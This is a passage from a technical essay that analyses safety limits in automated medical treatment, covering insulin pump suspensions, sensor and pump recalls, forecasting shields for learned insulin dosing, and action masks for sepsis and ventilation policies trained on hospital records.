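If the reading is stuck at 65, a rise in actual glucose won't restart the pump. With a two-hour limit, the pump withholds 2 units, and glucose eventually rises by 100, to 195. Without a limit, it would withhold 8 units over an eight-hour night. By the same arithmetic, glucose would rise by 400, and the person would be at risk of ketoacidosis by morning. If the alarm wakes them and they eat sugar to treat the supposed low, glucose rises even further.

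In the second example, the true level is 65 and the monitor reads 105. The pump keeps delivering insulin, and no alarm sounds. If the monitor always reads 40 too high, the pump stops only when the true level falls below 30, by which time the person may be unconscious.

Software that adds insulin makes this fault worse. Suppose it gives a correction when the reading is above 180 and aims for 110. At a true level of 145 the monitor shows 185, and the software delivers (185 − 110) / 50 = 1.5 units. The true level falls to 70, but the monitor shows the target of 110, so the log would show a successful correction.

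A designer could raise the threshold to 110, so that the pump stops in time even if the monitor reads 40 too high. But with an accurate monitor, the pump would stop at every level below 110, including much of the normal range. As with the small water tank, the margin against low glucose leaves too little room to avoid high glucose.

### Sensors that read too low, and sensors that read too high

In November 2025, Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors gave readings below the true level, and it traced the fault to one of several production lines (Abbott, 2025). The correction covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, and the company estimated that about half of them had already expired or been used. Abbott had received 736 reports of severe adverse events worldwide, including 57 in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, all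 outside the United States.

By 7 January 2026, serious injuries had risen to 860 and deaths remained at seven, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The agency put the recall in its most serious class.

According to the notice, the danger comes from people's treatment decisions. Someone who sees false low readings for a long time may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. The notice doesn't mention automated dosing as a cause, so the injuries and deaths are not evidence that pumps acted on false readings. Some of the sensors may well have been sending readings to pumps, because the notice explains where users with a connected insulin device can find the serial number. In an automated system, the harm would occur the same way, except that software would withhold the insulin instead of a person.

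The counts cover reports of harm associated with the sensors, and a false reading may not have caused every injury. We also can't calculate a reliable rate from them. In the United States, 57 reports from at most 1.5 million used sensors is at least one report for roughly every 26,000 sensors, but nobody knows how many of those sensors were faulty or how many injuries went unreported.

An earlier recall, in July 2024, concerned the opposite error. Abbott told customers to throw away Libre 3 sensors from three lots because a small number might read too high. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists two injuries and no deaths, and the agency warns of severe low blood sugar, which can cause seizures, coma and death. According to a copy of the agency's record in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2692-2024*, a user who sees a falsely high reading may calculate too large a correction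 dose or miss that glucose is already low.

A single false high reading is usually a more urgent danger than a false low one, because low glucose develops faster than high glucose. The 2024 recall for false highs led to far fewer reports than the later recall, but it covered only three lots, while the later one covered millions of sensors.

### When the pump stops itself

A pump can also withhold insulin when the glucose reading is correct. Pumps check for blockages, called occlusions, because a blocked tube delivers no insulin and may release the trapped insulin suddenly when it clears. Some of Tandem's Mobi pumps raised an occlusion alarm when nothing was blocking the flow. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a news report on the FDA's recall notice, the pump then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment. By 28 October 2026, Tandem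 had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

This hard limit worked as designed on a false input. The check registered a blockage that wasn't there, set the dose to zero, and kept it there. Unlike the MiniMed's low-glucose stop, it had no time limit, because restarting a pump with a real blockage doesn't get insulin into the body and may hide the problem. But when the alarm is false, the person gets no insulin from the pump for as long as they sleep through the alarm or ignore it.

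Even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a real blockage occurs in one of every 10,000 checks and the detector always finds it. If it also raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks, about ten out of eleven alarms are false. Users who learn this from experience may respond more slowly to all alarms, including real ones.

Tandem also recalled some Mobi pumps that detected a motor failure that hadn't happened. The pump has a vibration motor for alerts, and its software monitors an electric current, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports that the malfunction could stop insulin delivery and cut the connection to the glucose monitor. It affected more than 17,700 devices, and Tandem had received four reports of serious injuries.

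In a different model, the t:slim X2, faulty speaker wiring could stop insulin delivery, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for that pump. Delivery probably stops in that case because the pump can't sound an alarm for an overdose or a blockage. That reasoning is sound if stopping is harmless, but someone who depends on the pump may be safer with a silent pump that still delivers the preset rate than with one that delivers nothing, at least until they can replace it.

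Two recalls concerned the automated controller. In one, Control-IQ+ in version 7.9 of the pump software could misjudge the glucose trend after a gap in the monitor's data if the reading just before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL. According to the FDA record, this could lead to too much or too little insulin. For example, if the reading is 270 mg/dL before a 30-minute gap and 210 mg/dL after it, glucose fell by an average of 2 mg/dL per minute. Software that gets this slope wrong makes a wrong prediction even though both readings are correct. The recall covered only 85 pumps, and Tandem phoned their users the day after initiating it.

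The other recall covered 122,958 units. According to PlainRecalls, a site that republishes FDA records, certain software versions could deliver an unexpected automatic correction bolus when paired with a Dexcom G7 monitor, which could cause low glucose. The fault was in the part of the system that is supposed to enforce the dosing rules. A dose cap inside the same software may fail together with the calculation it restricts, which is an argument for putting the cap in a separate component.

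### Time limits, finger-sticks and fault detection

A longer time limit on insulin stops makes it less likely that the pump restarts while the person is still low, but it withholds more insulin if the low reading is false. The pump also needs a minimum running time between stops, so that repeated stops don't add up. If a pump whose sensor is stuck on a low reading keeps stopping for two hours and running for five minutes, the person gets almost no basal insulin. If it must run for four hours between stops, it withholds only a third of the basal dose.

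A finger-stick test measures glucose in a drop of blood with a separate meter. Like the robot's second distance sensor, it can reveal a constant bias. In both Libre 3 recalls, users were advised to use a meter when the sensor's readings didn't match their symptoms or, in the 2025 recall, their expectations.

Finger-stick tests prompted by symptoms catch false lows better than missed ones. A false reading of 65 mg/dL sets off an alarm, which gives a person who feels well a reason to test, but a false reading of 105 during a low gives no such reason. Some people with diabetes no longer feel the symptoms of low glucose, and a person who is asleep or confused may be unable to test at all. The FDA record copied by AI Analytics includes a similar concern about lows that come on suddenly. People who test only when they have symptoms therefore tend to miss the more dangerous error, and testing at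 fixed times would find some of these faults.

Software can look for faults by comparing the readings with predicted values. Glucose should normally rise after two hours without basal insulin. If the monitor still shows exactly 65, without the usual small fluctuations, it may be stuck. A reading that fluctuates around 65 is harder to interpret, because exercise or an earlier bolus could be keeping glucose low. As with the robot's camera, this comparison can miss a constant error.

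After the software flags its sensor as unreliable, it still has to control the pump. For the same invented patient as before, the table compares stopping the pump for three hours with running it at the preset rate for three hours, and shows the level each option eventually leads to.

| True level | Stop for three hours | Preset rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 210 | 60 |
| 100 | 250 | 100 |
| 250 | 400 | 250 |

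The preset rate is better at 100 and 250, but at 60 it leaves the person low. Stopping insulin raises glucose in all three cases, including the two where the person needed insulin. The right choice depends on which row applies, and the pump can't determine that from a sensor whose readings may be false. It can reduce the preset rate as a compromise, but it also has to sound an alarm so that someone tests the person's blood glucose.

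If the pump has failed, the fallback has to come from outside the device. For the false motor failure, the FDA notice told users to switch to the backup insulin delivery method their doctor had prescribed and to check their blood sugar regularly.

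## Learned insulin dosing on simulated patients it was not trained on

A controller that learns its doses by trial and error, unlike the pumps in the previous section, may have to treat people who respond to insulin differently from those it learned on. Kwon and colleagues tested this in simulation, first with learned policies alone and then with a shield that forecasts each dose's effect.

### The simulator

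The simulator has 30 virtual patients, split equally among children, adolescents and adults, who weigh between 24 and 111 kg. Each can have type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. People with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin but respond to it weakly.

Every five minutes, the policy recommends a bolus and an amount of carbohydrate to eat, either of which can be zero. The basal flow stays fixed. The policy observes the monitor's reading and trend, the insulin on board, the carbohydrate not yet absorbed, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. Few real patients could supply the last two reliably. The policy does not observe how sensitive the patient is to insulin.

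The simulator applies some hard limits even to the policies called "unshielded" below. It rejects a bolus if the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, if the last bolus was less than an hour ago, or if the patient has already had eight boluses that day.

### One patient for training, nine for testing

Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight algorithms for constrained problems. Some, such as PPO-Lag, adjust a penalty weight by the Lagrangian method. Others, such as constrained policy optimization (CPO), restrict each update so that the estimated cost stays within the budget. For each combination of diabetes type and age group, the policy learned from one patient in one-day episodes, then treated the other nine patients in the group for seven days each with no further training.

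Time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on new patients than on the training patient for seven of the eight algorithms. With CPO it fell from 87.3% to 76.7%, a loss of about two and a half hours a day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had barely learned the task and scored 36.7% on the patient it was trained on and 38.8% on the new ones.

The training patients may have been easier to treat than the others, a possibility the comparison can't rule out because it uses only one training patient and nine new patients in each group. PCPO's results are weak evidence against this, because its policies, though poor, did no worse on the new patients. A stronger test would repeat the training with a different patient each time.

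The budget was also loose. By the paper's formula, a steady glucose level of 60 mg/dL adds about 0.5 per step toward a budget of 100 per one-day episode. A policy could therefore keep a patient at 60 mg/dL for almost 16 hours a day and stay within the budget. Discounting would make the budget even looser. So even on the training patient, meeting the constraint did not mean that glucose stayed in range.

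### A forecast for every candidate dose

The shield's main component is a learned model that forecasts glucose for the next two hours. It contains several basis trajectories, which are typical ways in which glucose might respond. For each patient, the program finds the mix of these that best fits the patient's recent data:

choose w to minimise ‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where the columns of G are the changes in glucose that each basis trajectory predicted, y contains the changes that followed, and w contains the weights. The second term keeps the weights small. The computer can solve this directly, so adapting to a new patient requires no retraining.

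Suppose there are two basis trajectories, one for a strong response to insulin and one for a weak response. In one recent period, they predicted falls in glucose of 60 and 20 mg/dL, and the actual fall was 50. In another, they predicted falls of 40 and 20, and the actual fall was 35. Weights of ¾ and ¼ fit both periods exactly. If the two trajectories now predict falls of 80 and 40 after a proposed dose, the weighted forecast is a fall of 70, which would take glucose from 145 to 75. With equal weights, the predicted glucose level would have been 85.

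At each step, the shield takes the policy's most probable boluses, pairs each with every available meal size, and forecasts the result. It lowers an action's score if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL at any point, or rises above an upper threshold somewhat below 180. It would penalise the example dose with the fitted weights but not with equal weights.

Three other rules apply:

- If glucose is below 60, the shield favours 15 grams of rescue carbohydrate and penalises all insulin.
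- Between 60 and 80, it makes no forecasts. Kwon and colleagues found that small amounts of noise in this range made the shield recommend rescue carbohydrate again and again.
- Between 70 and 180, it penalises all but the two smallest bolus levels, whatever the forecast.

### Gains by type of diabetes

The table shows time in range on the new patients with the shield and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from the same policy without it.

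| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 85.5 (+4.7) | 95.1 (+13.5) | 80.0 (+5.2) |
| PPO-Lag | 85.6 (+8.1) | 93.0 (+14.2) | 81.8 (+4.5) |
| RCPO | 86.5 (+6.9) | 84.3 (+12.7) | 80.3 (+0.9) |
| CRPO | 83.8 (+7.8) | 86.5 (+8.0) | 85.6 (+11.8) |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.7 (+5.8) | 81.4 (+4.1) | 73.4 (+0.7) |
| FOCOPS | 82.6 (+3.1) | 76.7 (+3.5) | 79.7 (+5.4) |
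| CUP | 73.3 (−0.2) | 80.2 (+4.2) | 84.5 (+3.7) |
| PCPO | 35.1 (−0.1) | 43.6 (+2.0) | 45.1 (+2.9) |

Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of about 6 points in type 1 diabetes, but the average over all eight algorithms is 4.5, and it reaches about 6 only if CUP and PCPO are left out. The abstract's gains of 13 to 14 points are the two best results in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where the average is 7.8. Some results are also uncertain because each policy had only three training runs. RCPO's 84.3%, for instance, has a standard deviation of more than 10 points.

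The shield did little for weak policies because it only changes the probabilities of the actions the policy proposes. If most of those actions are bad, even the best one may not be good enough.

A separate test let patients ignore some of the advice. When they accepted only half of it, the shield still added 2 to 5 points. But when they accepted all of it, CPO gained only 3.5 points on average across the three types of diabetes, compared with 7.8 in the table above. The two experiments chose the size of the penalty differently, so the gain may depend heavily on how the designer tunes the shield.

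### Why the fixed rules often made control worse

For comparison, Kwon and colleagues built a shield from three fixed rules:

- Below 70 mg/dL, give 15 grams of rescue carbohydrate and block insulin.
- Above 250, force a correction bolus if less than 2 units are on board.
- Below 100 and falling, block all boluses.

The next table shows results for two algorithms on the new patients with type 1 diabetes. These results come from a second set of averages in the paper and differ slightly from those above. The risk index is a standard score that rises steeply at both extremes of blood glucose. It is about 22 at both 50 and 250 mg/dL, so a fall of about 60 mg/dL from the middle of the scale scores the same as a rise of almost 140.

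| Policy and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, none | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, forecasts | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag, none | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

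The fixed rules prevented more lows than the forecasts did, but they caused many more highs, and they raised the risk index for all eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes. In the simulated trajectories, a forced correction at 250 lowers glucose too far, the shield then gives carbohydrate, and glucose rises again.

The third rule can also block a dose that the patient needs. A patient whose glucose is 95 and falling slightly may be about to eat a large meal, and a bolus shortly before it would limit the rise. Without the bolus, the meal can push glucose past 250, where the second rule forces a correction. The 2-unit limit is also the same for a 24 kg child as for a 111 kg adult.

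Kwon and colleagues compare these rules with the low-glucose suspension in commercial pumps, but those pumps stop the basal flow during a suspension, while the simulator keeps it running. The results are therefore weak evidence about the two-hour suspension that Bergenstal and colleagues tested in people. They show that several reasonable rules can work badly together.

The forecasting shield was better overall but did not eliminate low-glucose events. With CRPO, they fell only from 13.1% to 10.3%. High-glucose events became slightly more common with half of the algorithms, although the paper describes a consistent reduction in both highs and lows.

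### The forecast-margin theorem

Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a shield of this kind. Let L be the lowest acceptable glucose level and ε a safety margin. The shield allows an action only if the forecast stays at or above L + ε throughout the forecast period. Suppose the probability that the forecast exceeds actual glucose by more than ε at any point in that period is at most α. Then an allowed action keeps glucose at or above L throughout the period with probability at least 1 − α.

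The proof takes three steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − α, true glucose is at least the forecast minus ε at every moment in the period.
2. The shield allowed the action, so the forecast is at least L + ε at every moment.
3. In the cases covered by step 1, true glucose is therefore at least L + ε − ε = L.

With L = 70 and ε = 10, the shield's threshold is 80. Forecasts that are too low can't cause a violation of the lower limit L, so the theorem only requires a bound on how much forecasts overestimate glucose. The same argument with the signs reversed covers high glucose.

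The bound α has to hold in each situation where the shield allows an action, not just on average. Suppose a certain dose always lowers glucose to 65, and the forecast is at least 15 too high in 5% of cases and accurate in the rest. The shield blocks the dose when the forecast is accurate and allows it when the forecast is too high. Averaged over all cases, α is 5%, but every dose the shield allows causes a low.

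Test data usually give only an average over cases, which can support the weaker claim that the shield allows a given dangerous dose in at most 5% of the cases where it checks one. The risk of allowing at least one dangerous action can grow with the number checked. If the shield checks ten dangerous actions and wrongly allows each in a different 5% of cases, it allows at least one of them in 50% of cases.

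The guarantee also applies only to low blood sugar that begins within the two-hour forecast. It does not cover a low caused by a later dose, which needs its own check.

### How the tested shield differs

The tested shield lowers the scores of forbidden doses by 5, 10 or 15, so these doses remain possible, as forbidden actions do in the strategy game. The theorem covers only the actions that the shield allows.

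The shield also leaves some actions unchecked, because it makes forecasts for only the most likely boluses. Suppose four bolus levels have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the shield checks the first three and lowers each of their scores by 10. The unchecked fourth level then has a probability of 99.9%. This follows from the rule as the paper describes it. It could happen above 180 mg/dL, where the separate penalty on large boluses doesn't apply, unless the program also penalises unchecked actions.

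Another problem is the gap in the forecasts between glucose levels of 60 and 80. The simulator rejects boluses when glucose is below 70, but at 75 the policy can still give one of the two smallest boluses, and nothing checks whether that dose will cause hypoglycemia.

Kwon and colleagues set the margin at roughly twice the model's typical forecast error, which was 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 1% of forecasts will be more than 10 mg/dL too high. But an appendix reports much larger errors on an unseen test set. The table shows the average error for each group in mg/dL and, in brackets, the chance that a forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high, calculated in the same way.

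| Age group | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 30.0 (40%) | 20.0 (35%) | 19.1 (34%) |
| Adolescents | 16.3 (31%) | 8.8 (18%) | 8.6 (18%) |
| Adults | 12.8 (27%) | 8.1 (16%) | 8.4 (17%) |

The percentages are rough because real errors may not follow a bell curve, and the theorem's α would be higher because it covers the whole two hours. They still show that the same margin gives different patients very different guarantees. If α is 40%, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of avoiding low blood sugar.

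Adapting the model to each patient reduced the average error by only 1% to 10% compared with one fixed set of weights for each diabetes type. But the fixed weights were averages over the test patients themselves, so the gain could be larger for a patient outside that group.

A wider margin is not always possible. For children with type 1 diabetes, the margin would have to be about 62 mg/dL to cut the chance of an overestimate at a given moment to 5%. The forecast would then have to stay above 132 mg/dL to prevent lows and below 118 mg/dL to prevent highs. No forecast can do both, so the shield would flag every action. The small water tank had the same problem when its gauge could be off by one level.

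### An error in the first reading

The forecast starts from the latest monitor reading and adds the predicted changes. If the reading is 15 mg/dL too high, every forecast value is also 15 mg/dL too high, even if the model predicts every change perfectly.

The margin of 10 mg/dL is smaller than the errors regulators tolerate. They allow up to 30% of readings in the normal range to be off by more than 15%, which is 10.5 mg/dL at a true level of 70 mg/dL.

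According to the appendix, the simulator models sensor noise by multiplying glucose by a slowly drifting factor between 0.9 and 1.1, adding random noise, and sometimes dropping a reading and repeating the last one. It also includes the delay between blood and tissue. If the true level is 130 and the factor is 1.1, the sensor reads 143. The shield then allows a dose that lowers glucose by 62, because the forecast minimum is 81, but the true level falls to 68.

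All the results above therefore include some sensor error, which counts in the shield's favour. But none of the experiments varies or removes this error, so they don't show how much of the remaining low glucose the error caused, or how the shield would perform with a worse sensor. Kwon and colleagues recommend further tests with noise and rare events, and warn that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts.

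### Margins that change during use

A fixed margin stays the same when forecasts get worse. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the margin during use. Its simulated robots have to avoid obstacles even though friction, mass, gravity and other properties change from one episode to the next. Like the insulin shield, it fits a mix of learned basis functions to recent data, in this case the robot's movements, and uses the result to predict the robot's next state.

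The shield samples several actions from the policy and gives each one a safety score:

score = predicted room to the hazard − 2LΓ,

where L is the largest change in room per unit of change in the state, and Γ is a conformal bound on the prediction error. If recent predictions have missed more often than the chosen rate of 2%, Γ grows. The shield picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score, so it never gets stuck but may carry out an action that it has judged unsafe.

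The theorem states that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where δ is the rate at which predictions miss their bound and ε̄ accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 2% and ε̄ = 0, up to 2% of steps may be unsafe. With ε̄ = 10%, the limit is 11.8%. The theorem says only that ε̄ lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing until the designer has a limit on ε̄. It also assumes that the conformal bound stays calibrated while conditions change.

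The tests used values of the hidden properties outside the training range, and more obstacles than in training. The full method, which also discourages risky actions during training, achieved high reward with few violations. The six comparison methods had a worse trade-off between reward and violations, even though they received the true values of the hidden properties. The method has not yet run on a physical robot.

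As with the robot's camera, this check can miss a constant bias. If a glucose monitor always reads 15 too high, both the forecast and the later reading used to check it are about 15 too high, so Γ stays small.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that starts from the worst case and relaxes the limit as evidence comes in. In one example, a train has to stop before a fixed point, but its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded value and θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and lets the train accelerate only if it could still stop in time under those bounds.

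Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s and can command braking of 1 m/s². If θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.1, the train brakes at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 m/s² or more and stops within 286 metres. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ is at most 0.05, it brakes at 0.9 m/s² or more and stops within 222 metres. An expert proves in advance that the shield is safe for all valid bounds, so tightening them never requires a new proof.

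An insulin shield could work the same way. In the first dosing example, one unit might lower glucose by up to 75 mg/dL, so the limit was 0.53 units. If evidence from the patient reduced that maximum to 60 mg/dL, the limit could rise to 0.67 units. The patient would get too little insulin at first, but the shield would not depend on an early guess of the patient's insulin sensitivity.

The train's bounds hold only with a chosen probability because the measurements are noisy. The example assumes Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. If the acceleration sensor always reads 0.1 m/s² too low, the estimated φ is also 0.1 too low, and the shield overestimates the braking by the same amount. More measurements narrow the bounds around the wrong value.

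*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) adds a check before a learned shield may become more permissive. The program uses one dataset to propose a larger safe set and a separate dataset to certify it, and keeps the old shield if certification fails. Using separate datasets helps prevent a change from being certified on the same lucky sample that led to it, but it can't expose a bias that affects both datasets.

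The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against giving the same safety label to a proof about a simplified model, a guarantee for bounded disturbances, and a good test result on hardware. It also recommends that designers report which sensors a safety mechanism depends on.

### Stricter limits on the dose

Other learned insulin controllers restrict the dose more directly. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses a learned model to forecast glucose over 30 minutes. If the proposed dose fails either of two tests, the program searches for the largest reduced dose that passes both, and gives no insulin if it can't find one. This is projection, as in the filters for the pendulum and the quadrotor. The program then applies fixed caps on insulin on board and late-night doses.

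After 30 days of training, the learned controller treated three virtual adults for 14 days each. Their glucose was in range 85% to 91% of the time and below 70 mg/dL between 1.7% and 9.1% of the time. This is a clear improvement on a conventional controller, under which glucose was low 10% to 25% of the time, but 9.1% is still more than two hours a day.

The forecast tests could miss low glucose in several ways. They cover only 30 minutes, while insulin acts for longer. The first test requires a weighted average of the forecast to stay above 120 mg/dL by a margin for uncertainty, but an average can stay above that level even if glucose is briefly low. The second test limits how fast glucose may fall, but the printed formula adds the margin instead of subtracting it. If the forecast is a fall of 0.5 mg/dL per minute with an uncertainty of 0.3, the true fall could be 0.8. The formula gives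 a fall of 0.2, which is within the limit of 0.3, so the dose is allowed. This may be only a misprint. The program also skips the forecast tests when glucose is high and rising, which is when an error in the monitor could lead to a large dose.

Liu and colleagues also describe testing the controller on a patient it was not trained on. They report 88.9% of time in range and 3.8% below 70 mg/dL in the text, but 91.3% and 1.7% in the results table. The comparison figures in the same passage are listed under a different patient in the table. The paper is therefore poor evidence that the method transfers to new patients.

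Researchers have also tried the other constraints described earlier. *A Safety Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning Technique for Automated Insulin Delivery* (Lops, Manfredi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of proximal policy optimization with an action mask. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues) adapts two methods to insulin dosing. One of them is Lagrangian and meets its constraint only on average.

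Some evidence suggests that learned dosing can tolerate sensor errors. *GUIDE* (2026), a paper on behavioural advice for people with type 1 diabetes, describes an earlier controller as robust to irregular meals and sensor errors. That controller used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data without trying out doses on patients. Robustness here means that control stayed good under the errors tested, but it does not guarantee that every dose is safe for all sensor errors up to a given size.

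## Learned treatment recommendations in hospital: sepsis, ventilation and insulin

A hospital can't let a program test doses on its patients, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning on records of what clinicians did and what happened next. But a shield or safety filter needs a model that covers every way a patient's condition could change, and nobody has such a model for critically ill patients. A hard limit can therefore guarantee that a dose stays below a ceiling, but not that the patient's condition stays in a safe range.

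In pressure-controlled ventilation, the machine controls the air pressure directly, so software can enforce a maximum, but how much oxygen reaches the blood depends on the patient's lungs. A lower pressure protects lung tissue but may leave too much carbon dioxide in the blood, so enforcing a pressure limit can make it harder to meet a carbon dioxide limit.

### Sudden jumps in a sepsis drug

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat severe cases with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are unclear. Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of both, on a public database of American hospital records. It chooses from 25 actions, each pairing one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses. Critics objected that it recommended vasopressors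 for patients with normal blood pressure. Its developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that it could have learned some incorrect decisions and was not ready for clinical use.

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for another fault, sudden changes in the vasopressor dose. The body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within minutes, so a change in dose acts quickly. A sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sharp fall can make blood pressure collapse. Clinicians therefore adjust the dose gradually, but nothing makes a policy do the same if it picks the best dose for the present state alone.

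Jia and colleagues trained a deep-learning version of the policy on 20,938 patients and tested it on another 2,160. The policy chooses among five vasopressor levels, with median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Doctors usually consider anything above 0.5 high. For 35% of the test patients, the policy jumped between the lowest and highest levels in a single step at least once.

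To reduce these jumps, Jia and colleagues made two changes. They added the latest change in dose to the state, and they added a penalty to the training objective:

λ · max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

| | Clinicians | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump between lowest and highest level | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Share of decisions that include a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
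| Reward estimated from past records | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The changes removed more than three quarters of the jumps, but the modified policy still made jumps in three times as many patients as the clinicians did. The threshold of 0.75 also misses the jump from 0.04 to 0.786, a change of 0.746, so that jump is not penalized and does not appear in the table.

Jia and colleagues tested the two changes only together, so it is also unclear which one helped. As printed, the penalty cannot guide training, because a slight shift in the network's values leaves the recommended level the same. The penalty therefore has zero slope almost everywhere, as the executed action does beyond the edge of a safety filter's safe range. Unless the program calculates the penalty differently, most of the improvement probably came from the new information in the state.

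A mask could rule out large jumps by removing every level too far from the previous dose. But the levels are too coarse for a strict limit. The top two are 0.516 apart, so with a maximum change of 0.5 per step, a patient already on the highest dose could never come off it. A looser limit would avoid this, but any limit that blocks the largest jumps would also block those that clinicians made in 2.6% of patients, and some of those jumps may have been responses to emergencies.

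### Masks from rules and masks from records

Designers usually decide what to forbid either by writing clinical rules or by excluding treatments that clinicians rarely gave to similar patients.

*Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* takes the first approach, although its learned model does not use reinforcement learning. The model recommends either high-flow oxygen through the nose or ventilation without a breathing tube, and a language model limits the choice to what guideline rules permit. Doctors can read and challenge such rules, and the rules still apply to a patient unlike any in the records. But they protect only against dangers that someone thought to write down, and here they also depend on the language model applying them correctly.

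The second approach excludes rarely tried actions because offline learning estimates their values unreliably. The policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so without this exclusion it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that, in practice, the policy cannot recommend a vasopressor in a state where the records show no vasopressor use.

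But how often a treatment was given does not establish whether it is safe. The following invented records cover 1,000 decisions for patients in similar states. The mask allows only treatments that appear at least ten times.

| Treatment | Times used | Deaths | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate dose | 690 | 69 (10%) | allows |
| High dose | 300 | 90 (30%) | allows |
| New drug | 4 | 0 | blocks |
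| Rescue treatment | 6 | 5 | blocks |

The mask allows the high dose, which has three times the death rate of the moderate dose, and blocks the new drug, which all four recipients survived. Four survivors are weak evidence, because even if the drug's true death rate were 30%, there would be a 24% chance that all four survive. The records therefore can't support recommending the drug, but it may still be the best option.

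The death rates don't establish the treatments' effects either, because doctors may have given the high dose to sicker patients and the rescue treatment to patients who were about to die anyway. If the state leaves out whatever made those patients sicker, researchers can't use the records to separate the effect of the treatment from that of the illness.

A mask built from old records also restricts a policy to past practice. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which presents a sepsis benchmark built from hospital data, warns that learned policies may do worse if treatment standards change. A mask that requires ten past uses of a treatment would exclude a newly recommended drug until someone rebuilt the mask with newer records.

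### Cutting 26,880 ventilator settings to 1,870

Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, apply a mask of this kind to mechanical ventilation. They used three public databases from Europe and the United States, with 12,572 adult patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation. Every hour, the policy chooses six settings:

- whether the machine controls volume or pressure;
- the breathing rate;
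- the volume of each breath;
- the driving pressure, which is the rise in pressure during a breath;
- the pressure that remains in the lungs between breaths;
- the share of oxygen in the air.

Clinicians divided each continuous setting into ranges, which gives 26,880 combinations. Only 1,870 of them, or 7%, appear in the data, and the mask removes the rest. Yousuf and colleagues argue that this removes dangerous combinations, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen, because clinicians avoid them. But they acknowledge that the policy may still propose an unsafe combination if it occurs in the data. Many of the 25,010 removed combinations may also be harmless ones that nobody happened to use.

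The mask is also the same for every patient. If one clinician used an extreme combination of settings on a patient with badly damaged lungs, that combination remains available for everyone. The training algorithm, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of settings that clinicians did not choose for similar patients, but this penalty can't rule any setting out.

A clinical rule could close some of these gaps. The policy can choose a driving pressure of up to 26 cmH₂O and a pressure between breaths of up to 20 cmH₂O. These add up to a peak of 46 cmH₂O, well above the limit of 35 in the ventilation study described next. A rule that caps the sum would block that combination even if it appears in the records.

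The mask also works with ranges, while a ventilator needs exact values. Yousuf and colleagues tested the effect of this by taking a policy that chooses exact values and converting its choices to ranges and back. They measured how typical the resulting settings were of the recorded treatment by average log-likelihood, where higher means more typical. It fell from −0.38 to −36 when they used the most common value in each range, and to −2,453 when they picked a value at random. An allowed range can therefore still lead to an unusual setting. The sepsis policy has the same problem, because its highest vasopressor level covers doses from 0.45 to about 1.0.

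### A high score on past records

On past records, the masked policy scored −5.42, against −8.83 for the clinicians. The score comes from fitted Q-evaluation, a common way to judge a policy without using it on patients. For each recorded step, the method trains a network to bring its estimate for the clinician's treatment closer to

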